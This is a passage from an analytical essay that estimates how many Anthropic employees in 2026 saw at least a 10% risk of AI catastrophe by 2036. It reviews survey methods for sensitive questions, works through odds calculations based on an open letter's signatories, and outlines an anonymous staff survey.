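In a list experiment, researchers split respondents at random into two halves, and each person reports only how many statements on a list are true of them. One half might see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than two years" and "I own a pet". The other half see the same four plus a fifth: "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2036." If the first half average 1.7 and the second 2.0, the extra 0.3 comes from the fifth statement, so about 30% of the staff agree with it.

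This assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the other four, and that they count honestly. Anyone who truthfully answers "five" reveals that the extra statement is true of her, so the designers have to pick harmless statements that rarely all apply to one person. The study that estimated Vladimir Putin's real popularity used this method.

The main weakness of a list experiment at a lab is that its estimates are imprecise. With 200 people in each half, and answers varying by a typical amount, an estimate of 30% would have a 95% interval of about 10% to 50%. Asking the same 400 people directly would narrow the interval to about 25% to 35%. A list experiment would need around 6,000 respondents to be that precise, which is more people than Anthropic employs.

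Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, wastes fewer answers. In one common version, each person secretly rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one says yes, anyone who rolls a six says no, and everyone else tells the truth, so nobody else can tell whether a particular yes was sincere. Among 300 people, the die will make about 50 say yes and about 50 say no, leaving about 200 who answer truthfully. If 110 people say yes in total, about 60 of the 200 truthful answers were yes, or 30%.

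The method fails if people don't follow the die. An employee who isn't worried may dislike saying that she is, even when the rules require it. If 20 of the 50 people who roll a one say no anyway, the estimate drops from 30% to 20%.

The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed a different solution in 2004, which he called a Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted. If 30% say they are worried but the typical prediction was 20%, each worried respondent scores the logarithm of 30/20, or +0.41, for that answer. Those who say they aren't worried score the logarithm of 70/80, or −0.13.

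Honest answers tend to score higher because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A worried employee will usually think worry is more common than her colleagues do, so she should expect the actual share of worried employees to exceed the average prediction. Prelec proved that honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest too, the group is large and everyone starts from the same background beliefs. That last condition is doubtful at a lab where safety researchers and salespeople hear very different conversations. A small prize for a high score is also unlikely to sway someone whose shares are worth millions.

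All three methods help with people who would otherwise give a false answer. They do nothing about people who ignore the invitation.

### An estimate for Anthropic

How many of Anthropic's staff were worried at the end of July 2026, if "worried" means a p(doom) of at least 10% by the end of 2036? The July letter is the best place to start, because 533 of them signed it. The share who signed is slightly uncertain because estimates of Anthropic's size differ. It is 11.2% using the June estimate of 4,747 staff in Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026), and 9.6% using LinkedIn's higher headcount.

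The calculation also needs two numbers that nobody has measured. One is the share of signers who were worried by this definition, since signers weren't asked for a probability. Evan Hubinger, who signed, probably was; CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports his estimate. Dario Amodei also signed, but his 25% estimate covers milder outcomes. The other number is the selection ratio for signing.

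| Input | Lowest | Central | Highest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who signed | 9.6% | 10.1% | 11.2% | Signature count and headcounts |
| Share of signers who were worried | 40% | 60% | 80% | Assumed |
| Selection ratio for signing | 2 | 3 | 6 | Assumed |

The assumed ratios are much lower than would be plausible for resignations, because the letter was mild and signing it had little downside for Anthropic employees. But a ratio of 1 would mean that fear of a catastrophe had no effect on signing, which is hard to believe.

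With the central numbers, the odds that a signer was worried are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing by the selection ratio of 3 gives odds of 0.5 among all staff, so one in three employees was worried.

| Selection ratio (assumed) | Worried staff if 40% of signers were (assumed) | If 60% were (assumed) | If 80% were (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 43% | 67% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 57% |
| 6 | 10% | 20% | 40% |

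The most extreme results, 10% and 67%, are also the least likely. The stronger the filter, the more worried the signers should be, but the 10% comes from combining a strong filter with less worried signers, and the 67% from combining a weak filter with very worried ones.

Surveys provide a second way to estimate insiders' beliefs. Between a quarter and a half of published AI researchers probably put the risk at 10% or more, after allowing for non-response. The Cybernews survey points to a similar share. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. These shares would be lower for a catastrophe by 2036, but they should be higher at Anthropic because it attracts people who worry about AI.

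If these two effects roughly cancel, technical staff make up half of the company, and 40% of them and 20% of everyone else are worried, then 30% of the company is worried. The staff split and the worried shares are assumptions. Worried shares of 25% and 10% would give about 18%, and shares of 60% and 35% would give about 48%.

Colleagues' reports are too vague to provide a number, but they make some estimates less plausible. If only one in ten employees were worried, Coxon, Marks and Hubinger would all have misjudged the company badly, which is possible because worried people confide in each other. Arun Rao's outside impression of "at least a large minority" also fits 20% to 50% better than 10%. If junior staff are less concerned than their leaders, as Marks implies, a two-thirds majority looks unlikely in a company that has grown so fast.

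The evidence suggests that about 30% of Anthropic's staff were worried six weeks before Coxon resigned, with a plausible range of 15% to 50%. In a company of 5,300, that is about 1,600 people, with a range of 800 to 2,650. The range rests on a judgement about which assumptions are reasonable, so it is not a 95% confidence interval.

Over the ranges assumed here, the share of signers who were worried affects the estimate most. Raising it from 40% to 80%, with the selection ratio at 3, raises the estimate from 18% to 57%. Raising the ratio from 2 to 6, with the share at 60%, lowers the estimate from 43% to 20%. If the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 10, it would matter more than the share, because the estimate would run from 60% down to 13%. The headcount doesn't affect the central estimate, because the signing share cancels out of the odds.

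The most influential of these assumptions is also the easiest to replace with data, because the letter's organisers could ask the 533 signers for their p(doom) by 2036. Even if only half replied, their answers would be better than a guess of 40% to 80%. The selection ratio is harder to learn, because somebody would have to question the people who didn't sign.

### A survey that would settle the matter

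A proper survey would make the estimate unnecessary. Anthropic would give an outside organisation its full staff list, and the organisation would invite 600 people at random. It would also invite every senior leader and report their answers separately, since there are too few of them to sample.

Everyone would answer the same question: "What is the probability that, by 31 December 2036, AI will have caused human extinction, the permanent loss of human control over civilisation, or the deaths of at least half of all people?" They would write a number instead of ticking a box, so that readers could count how many people put the probability at or above 1%, 10% or any other threshold. They could also answer "no estimate", which would show how many employees have never formed a view.

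People find a promise of anonymity more convincing if they can see how it will be kept. Millar's interviewers removed the identifying page in front of the respondent and posted it to Canada. The answers went separately to Chicago. An online survey could do something similar by having one organisation send the invitations and another receive the answers, so that neither holds both the names and the answers.

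The organisers should then follow up with the people who didn't reply. Millar's project had a response rate of about 65% after five months, and raised it to 79% by training interviewers to persuade reluctant people and asking the agencies that had resettled the emigrants to vouch for the project. Persuading everyone is expensive, so the organisers could instead choose some of the non-responders at random and put all the effort into them.

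Suppose, with invented numbers, that 420 of the 600 reply and 35% of them are worried. The organisers pick 60 of the other 180 at random, telephone them repeatedly and get answers from 48, of whom 25% are worried. Those 48 represent all the non-responders, so the estimate for the company is 70% of 35% plus 30% of 25%, or 32%. The 12 who never answered represent 6% of the sample, so the estimate would be 30.5% if none of them were worried and 36.5% if all of them were. Sampling error would add about five points either way.

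A separate sample should cover everyone who left in the past two years, including people who left quietly. The lab would have to release them from any confidentiality terms that might stop them answering. Millar asked emigrants about the last normal period of their lives before they applied to leave, because the decision itself changed their circumstances. Former employees could likewise give both their current probability and the one they would have stated six months before they resigned. They would remember the earlier figure imprecisely, but a large gap would suggest that some of their worry developed around the time they left or afterwards.

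Finally, the survey should ask whether people signed the July letter, spoke to a reporter or publicly explained why they left. If 18% of worried employees and 6% of the others had signed, the selection ratio for the letter would be 3. Researchers could then apply that ratio to the signatures from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although the risks of signing may have been different there.
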